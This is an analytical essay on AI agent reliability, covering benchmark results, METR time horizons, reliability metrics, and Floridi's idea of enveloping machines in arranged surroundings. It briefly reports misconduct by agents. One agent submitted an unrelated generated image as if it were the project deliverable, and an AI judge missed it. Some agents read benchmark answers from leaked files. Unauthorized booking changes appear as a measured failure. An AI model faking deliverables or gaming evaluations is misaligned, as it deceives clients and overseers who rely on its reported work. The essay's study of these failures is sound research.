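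Clocks are hard because the model has to find the hands, tell them apart, judge their angles and turn the angles into a time, and an error at any step makes the answer wrong. Researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. VentureBeat reports that the models improved on familiar designs but not on distorted dials or thinner hands. This is close to Marcus's earlier warning that training fixes specific examples but leaves the underlying weakness.

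General ability has also been a poor guide to which models read clocks well. On the ClockBench leaderboard, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 set to reason at length scored 11.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model at the time, came last in the April results. Still, the best score nearly quadrupled in well under a year, and the April figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the gap may well be smaller now. A factory that needs software to read its dials could also install digital sensors instead of waiting for better models.

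The Remote Labor Index is the most important of these tests for practical work. Human judges compare what the agent delivers with a professional's work for the same brief. Hinchcliffe reports the latest score, 41.3% for Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's published comparisons. Opus 5.5 previously led the leaderboard at Scale Labs, which runs the human judging, with 21.25%, followed by Astra with 20.83%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the gain on this test as showing that the new model can do things that were impossible before.

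The best agent still fails almost three in five projects, down from 39 in 40 a year earlier. In one failed project from the July results, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In another, an architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen 3D model with no surface detail and used an image generator to make an attractive but unrelated picture of a bathroom.

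The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human judges, and tuned it to agree with them on older models. When it judged GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of the projects, while people passed 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of task AI agents find difficult. If a company has one AI check another's work, the checker may therefore miss some failures.

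The organisers took care of access and permission, and gave the agent the brief, the client's files and the software, so we can learn little about either from these failures. The agent mostly lacks skill, which AGI would have by definition. People who expect AGI to end today's failures can fairly cite the Remote Labor Index as evidence, especially given how fast the score is rising.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person would still have to find the missing third and do it. Hong, Burnham and Bye argue that most benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because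 their designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train for the test. Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weak spots have also changed, and are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull. When he asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game with bells to ring. It also explained poetic rhythm very confidently, without taking into account what Auden had written on the subject. The model detected none of these problems on its own, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

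Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the AI's taste or his own instructions, and I think his doubt is reasonable. A human designer might also have started with something dull, but she would have learned his taste over time, as Patel's video editors do. If that is the main difference, the AI lacks the ability to learn on the job, which Humanity's Last Exam doesn't measure.

### Why programming came first

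AI became useful in programming earlier than in most other work, partly because programming suits language models unusually well. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real problems reported in open-source software, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to VentureBeat.

Almost everything a programmer works with is text, including the code, the error messages, the manuals and usually the request for a change. Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than a payment to the wrong supplier, because software teams keep every earlier version of their code. An agent can try a change on a separate copy, and the team can discard that copy if the change goes badly.

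Programmers also write automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and report whether it does what it should. An agent can make a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again, many times an hour, without a person watching. Developers can use the same tests in training, where a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and a computer can mark every attempt. Most office work has no equivalent, so no automatic check catches the mistake when an accounts clerk ignores a delivery rule that only one colleague remembers.

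People who think capability is what matters can argue that coding agents became useful because the models improved, not because software companies reorganized. Companies already had code, tests and version histories when GPT-2 came out, but GPT-2 could do nothing with them. They can add that the skill carries over to unfamiliar work. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, for which he could find no public instructions. The model studied the keyboard's two control apps and worked out how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games, all on the first try.

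People who stress the surroundings think agents did well in programming because programmers had already done the enveloping over decades. Programmers built tests and version records for their own benefit, but these also made their work easy for a machine to take up. On this account, other professions will now have to do their own enveloping.

Both explanations fit what happened with SWE-bench. Once the working environment is well organized, only the model's ability is left to improve, and a better model fixes the failures. The SWE-bench results are therefore strong evidence about programming, but much weaker evidence about work in accounts departments.

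A code change can pass every automatic test and still be clumsy or hard for the next person to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a change is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the best score is 49.1%, for Fable 5.2, followed by Astra at 42.8%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so the gap between 49% and the nearly 100% scored there doesn't measure how much tests miss. But the gap does suggest that agents are much further along with the part of programming that a computer can check.

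But the Remote Labor Index is evidence that models are also improving at work that only a person can judge. No automatic test exists for a good animation or a well-made ring, yet the best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. These projects do share one advantage with programming, which is that people had done the preparation before the agent started.

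## Why an able agent can still be unreliable over a long task

An agent can have every skill a long job requires and still fail, because the job gives it many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the invoice agent also has to close the company's books at the end of each month. It lists the payments that left the bank, matches them to invoices, corrects wrong entries, converts foreign currencies and adds everything up. Most of these steps use the results of earlier ones, so one wrong exchange rate makes every total that depends on it wrong.

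### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. It then gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Someone watching the agent for an afternoon might not notice the difference between one mistake in 100 steps and one in 1,000, but that difference could determine whether the company can use the agent for its accounts.

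The agent can improve just as much without making fewer mistakes. Suppose it still makes a mistake at one step in 100, but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they affect anything else. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the agent again completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. If it repaired 99 out of 100 mistakes, it would succeed about 99% of the time.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Automated tests help catch mistakes in programming, but accounting software may accept a wrong exchange rate without showing an error. The agent also has to notice the mistake in time, since correcting a supplier's bank details does little good after the money has been sent.

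The formula simplifies real work, where some mistakes are harmless and others come in groups. For example, an agent that misunderstands the currency rules will probably get many steps wrong in the same month. Grouped mistakes spoil fewer jobs than the same number of scattered ones. If all of an agent's mistakes happened in one month out of 100, it would succeed in the other 99, even though its average accuracy per step was still 99%.

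The formula also applies only when the steps form a single job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, an agent that handles 100 unrelated invoices with 99% accuracy will get about one wrong, and the other suppliers will still be paid the right amount.

### Time horizons and half-lives

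METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

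Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. If h is that horizon and t is the length of the task, the agent succeeds with probability

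S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a horizon of 16 hours completes a 16-hour task half the time, a 32-hour task a quarter of the time, and a task of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. We get the last figure by setting S(t) to 0.99 and solving for t, which gives h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 × h.

This is the earlier formula in another form. Sixteen hours is about 69 steps of 14 minutes each, and an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69 in a row half the time. A company could therefore give this agent two days' work if it can accept failure half the time, but only about 14 minutes' work if it can accept just one failure in 100.

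### METR's newest measurements

Horizons have grown quickly in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed rather than measured how long they would take a person. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

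METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and uses some much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), in The Information, reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

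If that means 40 hours at METR's usual 50% threshold, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. The 99% horizon would need about six doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take about three and a half years at the pace Kwa and colleagues found, but less than two years at the latest pace. So if the trend continues, even a large gap between what an agent can sometimes do and what it can do dependably may not last long.

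These figures are for tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR expects horizons to vary enormously across different kinds of paid work. Models did much worse on the tasks in its November update that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

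METR (2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier evaluation, which tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A misread instruction is particularly bad in a long task because the agent can carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

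Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons may also be shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon inside Google. Naam inferred the METR estimates from models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap this large would probably remain even with a fair amount of error in them.

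### Where a constant failure rate fits poorly

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible formula to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the original formula. If k is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has already got a long way is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives these success rates:

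| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The constant rate therefore predicts too little success on very long tasks and too much on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon drops from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. But the same calculation for people gives less than a second, which is absurd, so the formula is unreliable for such short tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

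Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a company can't count on making an agent much more dependable by cutting half-hour jobs into five-minute ones.

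The human times are uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the lengths of the horizons.

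A more basic problem is that an agent's failures are only partly random. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks.

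This could also explain why the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. If some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, it tends to fail the hard ones early, so the attempts still running are mostly at easier tasks. The risk of failure could then stay constant within each task while the average across the remaining attempts falls.

When GPT-5 fails a task every time, it probably lacks an ability the task requires, and AGI would have that ability if a competent person does. If it succeeds on only some attempts, it can clearly do the task, so the problem is reliability.

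### Measuring reliability separately

Time horizons combine both kinds of failure in one number. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate them. They borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers look at how a machine fails as well as how often. They used twelve measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
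- *Robustness* is whether it copes with reworded instructions, software faults and changes in the format of its data.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, such as by changing a booking without authorization, and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

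Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks may be easier to do consistently because they are more structured, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. They don't rule out other explanations. If they are right, a company could make an agent more reliable by giving it a more structured job, without waiting for a better model.

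Agents mostly coped with software faults, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models were also better at estimating how often they would be right, but on GAIA their confidence scores had not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence estimates its overall accuracy correctly, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which invoices to check.

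### Two agents with the same accuracy

The measure of outcome consistency shows what an accuracy score leaves out. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of attempts that succeed, p̂, and calculate

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The overall score is the average across all tasks.

Suppose two agents are both 90% accurate. The first always fails the same one in ten tasks, perhaps because it can't read a particular supplier's invoices. Its success rate on each task is either 1 or 0, and both rates give a score of 1, so its average score is 1. The second agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Over many attempts, its score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

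Once the company knows which supplier's invoices the first agent gets wrong, it can give them to a clerk. Repeating the work wouldn't help, because the agent would fail in the same way each time. Repetition does help the second agent, if its mistakes are independent. The company could have it read each invoice three times and accept any answer that comes up at least twice, which would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%. This works for reading an amount but not for paying a supplier, because each repetition would send another payment.

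The formula in the final paper corrects a mistake in an earlier draft, which gave zero to any task on which an agent's attempts didn't all end the same way. With five attempts per task, the second agent would score about 0.59 on average under the old formula and about 0.71 under the corrected one. The corrected score is somewhat above the long-run figure of 0.64 because five attempts sometimes agree by luck.

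The final version also adds GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, all of them were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability hadn't improved nearly as fast. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

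The researchers also found faults in their own test setup. Some agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers in a file or on public websites, and the researchers closed these loopholes. Agents had also failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Anyone who saw only the scores might have blamed the models' spreadsheet skills.

### Do accuracy and reliability rise together?

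An agent that never makes a mistake is also perfectly consistent, so people who expect AGI to end these failures can reply that enough capability must eventually bring reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Developers also keep setting harder tasks as models improve.

The dashboard is better evidence for the reply. Its more accurate agents tend to be more reliable, although reliability rises much less than accuracy. Across its 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, the success rate rises from 16.7% to 80%, while the reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.85.

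However, predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between those two agents, and the method of scoring it favours accurate agents. The researchers compare an agent's stated confidence with what happened, so an agent that always claimed to be completely certain would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. That score would rise as the agent got more answers right, even if it never learned to recognize a wrong one.

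Outcome consistency has a much weaker link to accuracy. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, largely because it kept failing, and the four most reliable agents scored only slightly higher, between 0.81 and 0.87. One agent with 50.3% accuracy scored only 0.55, which suggests that agents may become less consistent for a while as they improve, when they can do many tasks but not every time.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and doesn't include Astra or Fable 5.2. It is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but it doesn't show whether reliability has begun to catch up in the newest models.

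Better models may also be better at repairing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. That is a direct reason to expect further progress to help with long tasks.

Hamilton's results are compatible with agents getting better at repairing their mistakes, even though k stayed around 0.6 as models improved and didn't move towards the human figure. An agent that repairs nine mistakes out of ten throughout a task would have a lower failure rate at every point, without any change in k. Hamilton did find that newer models had lower failure rates throughout.

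### People are unreliable too

The professionals who attempted METR's tasks also failed many of the long ones. According to Ord's reading of the data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. On 12-hour tasks they succeeded more than 20% of the time, but with a constant failure rate they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. People may be better at going back and fixing their mistakes. Part of the difference could also come from mixing people of different abilities, since the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

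These people were skilled but new to the work. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, which makes the results unusually relevant to the new-employee test. If a competent newcomer would fail a long task as often as the agent does, an AGI that only matched the newcomer would fail just as often. To fail less often, it would need to be better than a person or have the help that people get with long jobs, such as a colleague to ask and someone to check the accounts before they go out.

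## How surroundings are arranged so that machines can work

People can make a machine more dependable by changing its surroundings as well as by improving the machine itself. Someone washing dishes by hand, for example, looks at each plate and scrubs harder where food has stuck. A dishwasher can't scrub or tell a plate from a saucepan lid. It sprays hot water and detergent inside a waterproof box, which keeps the kitchen from flooding, and racks hold the plates where the spray will reach them.

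Luciano Floridi, the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center, often uses this example to explain enveloping. The word comes from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach (Floridi, *Enveloping the World*). In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) points out that car makers build an artificial environment around their robots rather than sending them out into the world to build cars. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argues that people have been doing something similar to the rest of the world for decades without fully realizing it.

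Floridi (2020), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, describes part of this process as translating difficult problems into complex ones. In his terms, a difficult task, such as tying a shoelace, requires skill, while a complex task, such as playing chess, requires a lot of computing. Machines have usually handled complex tasks much better than difficult ones. In 2016 Nike sold a shoe with a sensor, a motor and a cable that tighten it around the foot. The shoe is more complicated than an ordinary one, but it can be fastened without a robot that ties laces.

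### Four steps in a warehouse

Amazon's warehouses show how enveloping works on a large scale. In an older warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect goods. A robot doing the same job would have to find its way among people, recognize an enormous range of products and take each one off a crowded shelf. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots avoid nearly all of that. They drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker, who takes out what the customer ordered.

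To use these robots, Amazon had to *limit variation*. The robots drive on a flat floor behind fences, where people don't normally walk, and they carry shelving units of a standard design. Furniture and other bulky goods go to different buildings. Amazon pays for the floors, the fences and the extra buildings, and it can't easily use the robots' space for anything else.

Amazon also had to make things readable to machines. Each robot works out its position from a grid of barcodes on the floor, so it doesn't need to recognize its surroundings. The products have barcodes too, so a scanner can identify a teapot without recognizing the object itself. Sellers who store goods with Amazon bear much of the cost, because they must make sure that its scanners can identify every unit. Small sellers have to do this even if the robots save them no money.

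The *interfaces*, the points where one part of the system passes work to another, have to stay fixed. The robot must fit under the shelf, the software must send the right shelf to the right worker, and a screen must show the worker which compartment to reach into. This makes it harder for Amazon to change the system, since a better shelf is no use if thousands of existing robots can't lift it. Floridi describes the same kind of lock-in in older technologies, such as trains that depend on railways and coal.

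Finally, Amazon sends *exceptions* to people. The biggest exception is picking up the goods, since one compartment may hold a jumble of boxes, bags and soft toys. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who started programming robot arms in the late 1970s, calls dexterous manipulation "fiendishly hard" for robots, though he can easily pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking. People also deal with accidents. If something falls onto the robots' floor, a trained worker fetches it, wearing a vest that makes nearby robots slow down and keep away.

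This arrangement may harm workers. *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis*, Will Evans's 2020 investigation for Reveal, reported that serious injuries were about 50% more common in Amazon's warehouses with robots than in those without. Amazon disputed Reveal's account. The robots spare workers miles of walking, but the workers then stand in one place and repeat the same movements faster. The comparison can't separate the effect of the robots from that of the targets Amazon sets for workers, which the company could lower without removing any robots.

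In 2011 Floridi warned that people might have to adjust to their machines because nothing else would work as well. In Syndicate's symposium on Floridi's work, Alessandro Blasimme says the biggest ethical question about enveloping is whether people are its purpose or merely a means to it. The worker who stands at a station all day and takes goods from whichever shelf arrives is partly a means.

Better robots reduce the number of exceptions. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses. People handle the rest. Vulcan's greater ability replaced one part of the arrangement, but the robot still depends on the barcodes, shelves and software that were already there.

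### Success without intelligence

Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, argues that machines can now act successfully without any intelligence, largely because people have filled the world with sensors, data and devices that suit them. Good results don't show how they were produced. A visitor who sees clean plates, for example, can't tell whether a person or a dishwasher cleaned them.

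In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi imagines a person and an AI assembling a million-piece jigsaw from opposite sides of a transparent screen. The AI's pieces are blank and white, and it works out which ones fit together through millions of steps of computation. The person sees a painting appear and wrongly assumes that the AI must understand it too.

Floridi is equally dismissive of AGI, which he calls "true AI". He accepts that it is logically possible but considers it "utterly implausible". He argues that nobody knows how to begin building it, partly because we understand so little about our own brains, and that nobody has explained how an intelligent being could emerge from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He also warns against assuming that rapid progress will continue, citing *The Economist*'s joke that turkeys, which had more than doubled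 in weight since 1929, would be as big as people in 150 years.

Some of Floridi's evidence is now out of date. In 2022 he called the Turing test a very low bar that no AI had ever cleared, but machines have since passed it. In his 2016 article, he said that his robot vacuum cleaner would never book a holiday with his credit card. Robot vacuum cleaners still can't do this, but other AI systems can now book travel. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he mocks a chatbot for failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, although he admits that developers' updates soon remove most such errors.

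Floridi can reply that these successes only show how much a machine can do without understanding. He told Public Seminar that our age would be remembered for discovering this. But the reply also weakens his case against AGI, because if a machine doesn't need understanding to succeed, its lack of understanding is no reason to expect it to fail. A system could do everything a competent accountant does without understanding any of it and still count as AGI under a definition based on what it can do.

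### If Floridi is wrong about AGI

If someone built an AGI that could control a robot as well as a person controls their body, it could wash dishes at a sink, and nobody would need to build a box around it. Floridi accepts that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping. His argument that machines can succeed only in arranged surroundings would not hold for such an AGI.

Arranging the surroundings could still be worth the money. People buy dishwashers even though they have the general intelligence and the hands to wash dishes themselves. Car factories often have someone sort parts into the right order before the parts reach the assembly line, a job called kitting. The assembly workers could find the right bracket themselves, but it would waste their time and they would sometimes pick the wrong one. A well-organized factory would also save AGI time and reduce its mistakes.

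Whether preparing a building pays off depends on how often the job comes up. If preparation costs $1 million and saves 10 cents per item, the company recovers the cost after 10 million items. If a better robot works so well in an ordinary building that preparation saves only 2 cents per item, the company would need to handle 50 million items. A huge warehouse might still prepare its building, but a smaller one would buy the better robot and skip the preparation.

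The greatest benefit of AGI might therefore be in places where nobody could afford the preparation, such as a repair shop that gets a different broken machine every day. A site that handles the same few objects millions of times would have much less reason to abandon its barcodes and conveyor belts. This could change if AGI also made the preparation cheaper.

### Envelopes for safety

Floridi mainly explains why machines succeed, while the philosopher of technology Scott Robbins, in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), asks when it is acceptable to use them. Modern AI is often opaque: nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. Some people would require it to explain its decisions, but Robbins objects that this could rule out useful systems. A program that recognizes skin cancer may work well because it doesn't use reasons a person could put into words. He would instead restrict where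 opaque systems work and what they can do, so that they can be useful without harming anyone.

According to Robbins, people need to know five things in order to build such an envelope:

- *Training data* are the examples from which the system learned. Skin cancer programs that learned mostly from pictures of fair skin do badly on darker skin.
- *Boundaries* determine which situations the machine may face. A robot vacuum cleaner faces one floor of a home, which its owner can check for hazards, whereas a robot that guided blind people outdoors could face almost anything.
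- *Inputs* are the information that the machine receives, including how it combines data from different sensors.
- *Function* is the job people want it to do. "Wash the dishes" is too vague, because it might or might not include collecting them from around the house and putting them away afterwards.
- *Outputs* are all the things the machine can do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only make legal moves, so its outputs are harmless whatever information it receives.

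Robbins gives the example of a program that checks emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. Its only possible outputs are "yes" and "no". A wrong "yes" might send an ambulance unnecessarily, while a wrong "no", he argues, leaves the caller no worse off than without the program. People can therefore judge the risk without knowing how the program works. His argument slightly understates the risk, since a busy operator might trust a wrong "no" and stop asking questions.

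Robbins contrasts this program with a robot that decides which hospital patients need help first. The robot could face countless situations, and a mistake could kill someone. He concedes that it might do less harm than people, but thinks testing this would be nearly impossible, especially before hospitals used it. A hospital could start by having the robot rank patients while nurses made the actual decisions, then checking which ranking better matched how ill the patients turned out to be. This would be a slow way to learn about rare emergencies.

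More capability doesn't obviously weaken the safety argument. A system that can do more things can also do more kinds of damage, and Robbins says his requirements would exclude general AI. This didn't trouble him in 2019 because he thought general AI was not even on the horizon. Today it is a serious drawback. A strict version of his rule would also exclude human nurses, since nobody can list everything a nurse might see or do. Hospitals accept nurses without such a list because hospitals have long experience of how people behave and can hold nurses responsible for mistakes.

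A company has much less experience with a new AI system, but it can use the AlphaGo solution and restrict the system's outputs. If the invoice agent can prepare payments but can't send them, the company can let it read any invoice without risking its money. The restriction would still work even if the agent were as clever as anyone in the accounts department.

### Two robot tests from 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into movements. DeepMind tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2.

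*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, describes a robot that did kitting, which meant taking metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and putting them into the matching containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the whole job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

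That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test of general-purpose language models. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It is tempting to subtract one result from the other and conclude that a well-organized factory is worth 35 percentage points, but the tests have almost nothing in common:

| | Mercedes-Benz trial | Artificial Analysis test |
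|---|---|---|
| Robot | A real humanoid | A simulated humanoid |
| Work | One kitting job | Ten different tasks |
| AI | Models made for robots | General-purpose language models |
| Best result | 96% | 61 of 100 attempts |

Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. Astra might do better if it only had to pack brackets, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 might do worse on the ten simulated tasks. To measure the effect of the surroundings, researchers would have to test the same robot and model on the same job, both in a carefully arranged place and in an ordinary one.

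Preparation also helped at Mercedes, but some of it involved training the robot. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, a few weeks of extra training had improved the model's performance considerably, and performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. This training adapted the machine to the factory, which is the opposite of enveloping. But the factory had already limited the variety of parts and provided a fixed order and a container for each one.

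Even the 96% is hard to interpret, because DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 attempts out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt means placing one bracket, and mistakes are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only about two thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If it means filling a whole container, one container in 25 would have a mistake. On a line that used one container a minute, somebody would have to fix a mistake about every 25 minutes.

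The model's results on other tasks are better evidence that capability matters. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares it with an earlier model on the same jobs. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush. The sweeping result is impressive progress, but someone who wants a clean floor today would do better to buy a robot vacuum cleaner, which needs neither a brush nor a dustpan.

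### Could general machines use places built for people?

These improvements support a serious objection to enveloping. The world is already full of buildings, tools and vehicles designed for people. If a robot could climb stairs, open doors and use an ordinary screwdriver, nobody would have to rebuild anything for it. Such a robot might be very expensive to develop, but it would only have to be developed once, whereas enveloping requires work in every new place. The repair shop could use the same model of robot as a hotel or a farm. Enveloping would then look like a temporary solution until machines improved.

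Robots are already moving in this direction. In July 2026 DeepMind showed a humanoid that could walk across a room and tidy up, although The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* stressed that it still fell far short of a person's ease and skill. The objection only requires that robots eventually match people, whatever they can do today, and human bodies prove that such a general-purpose machine is physically possible.

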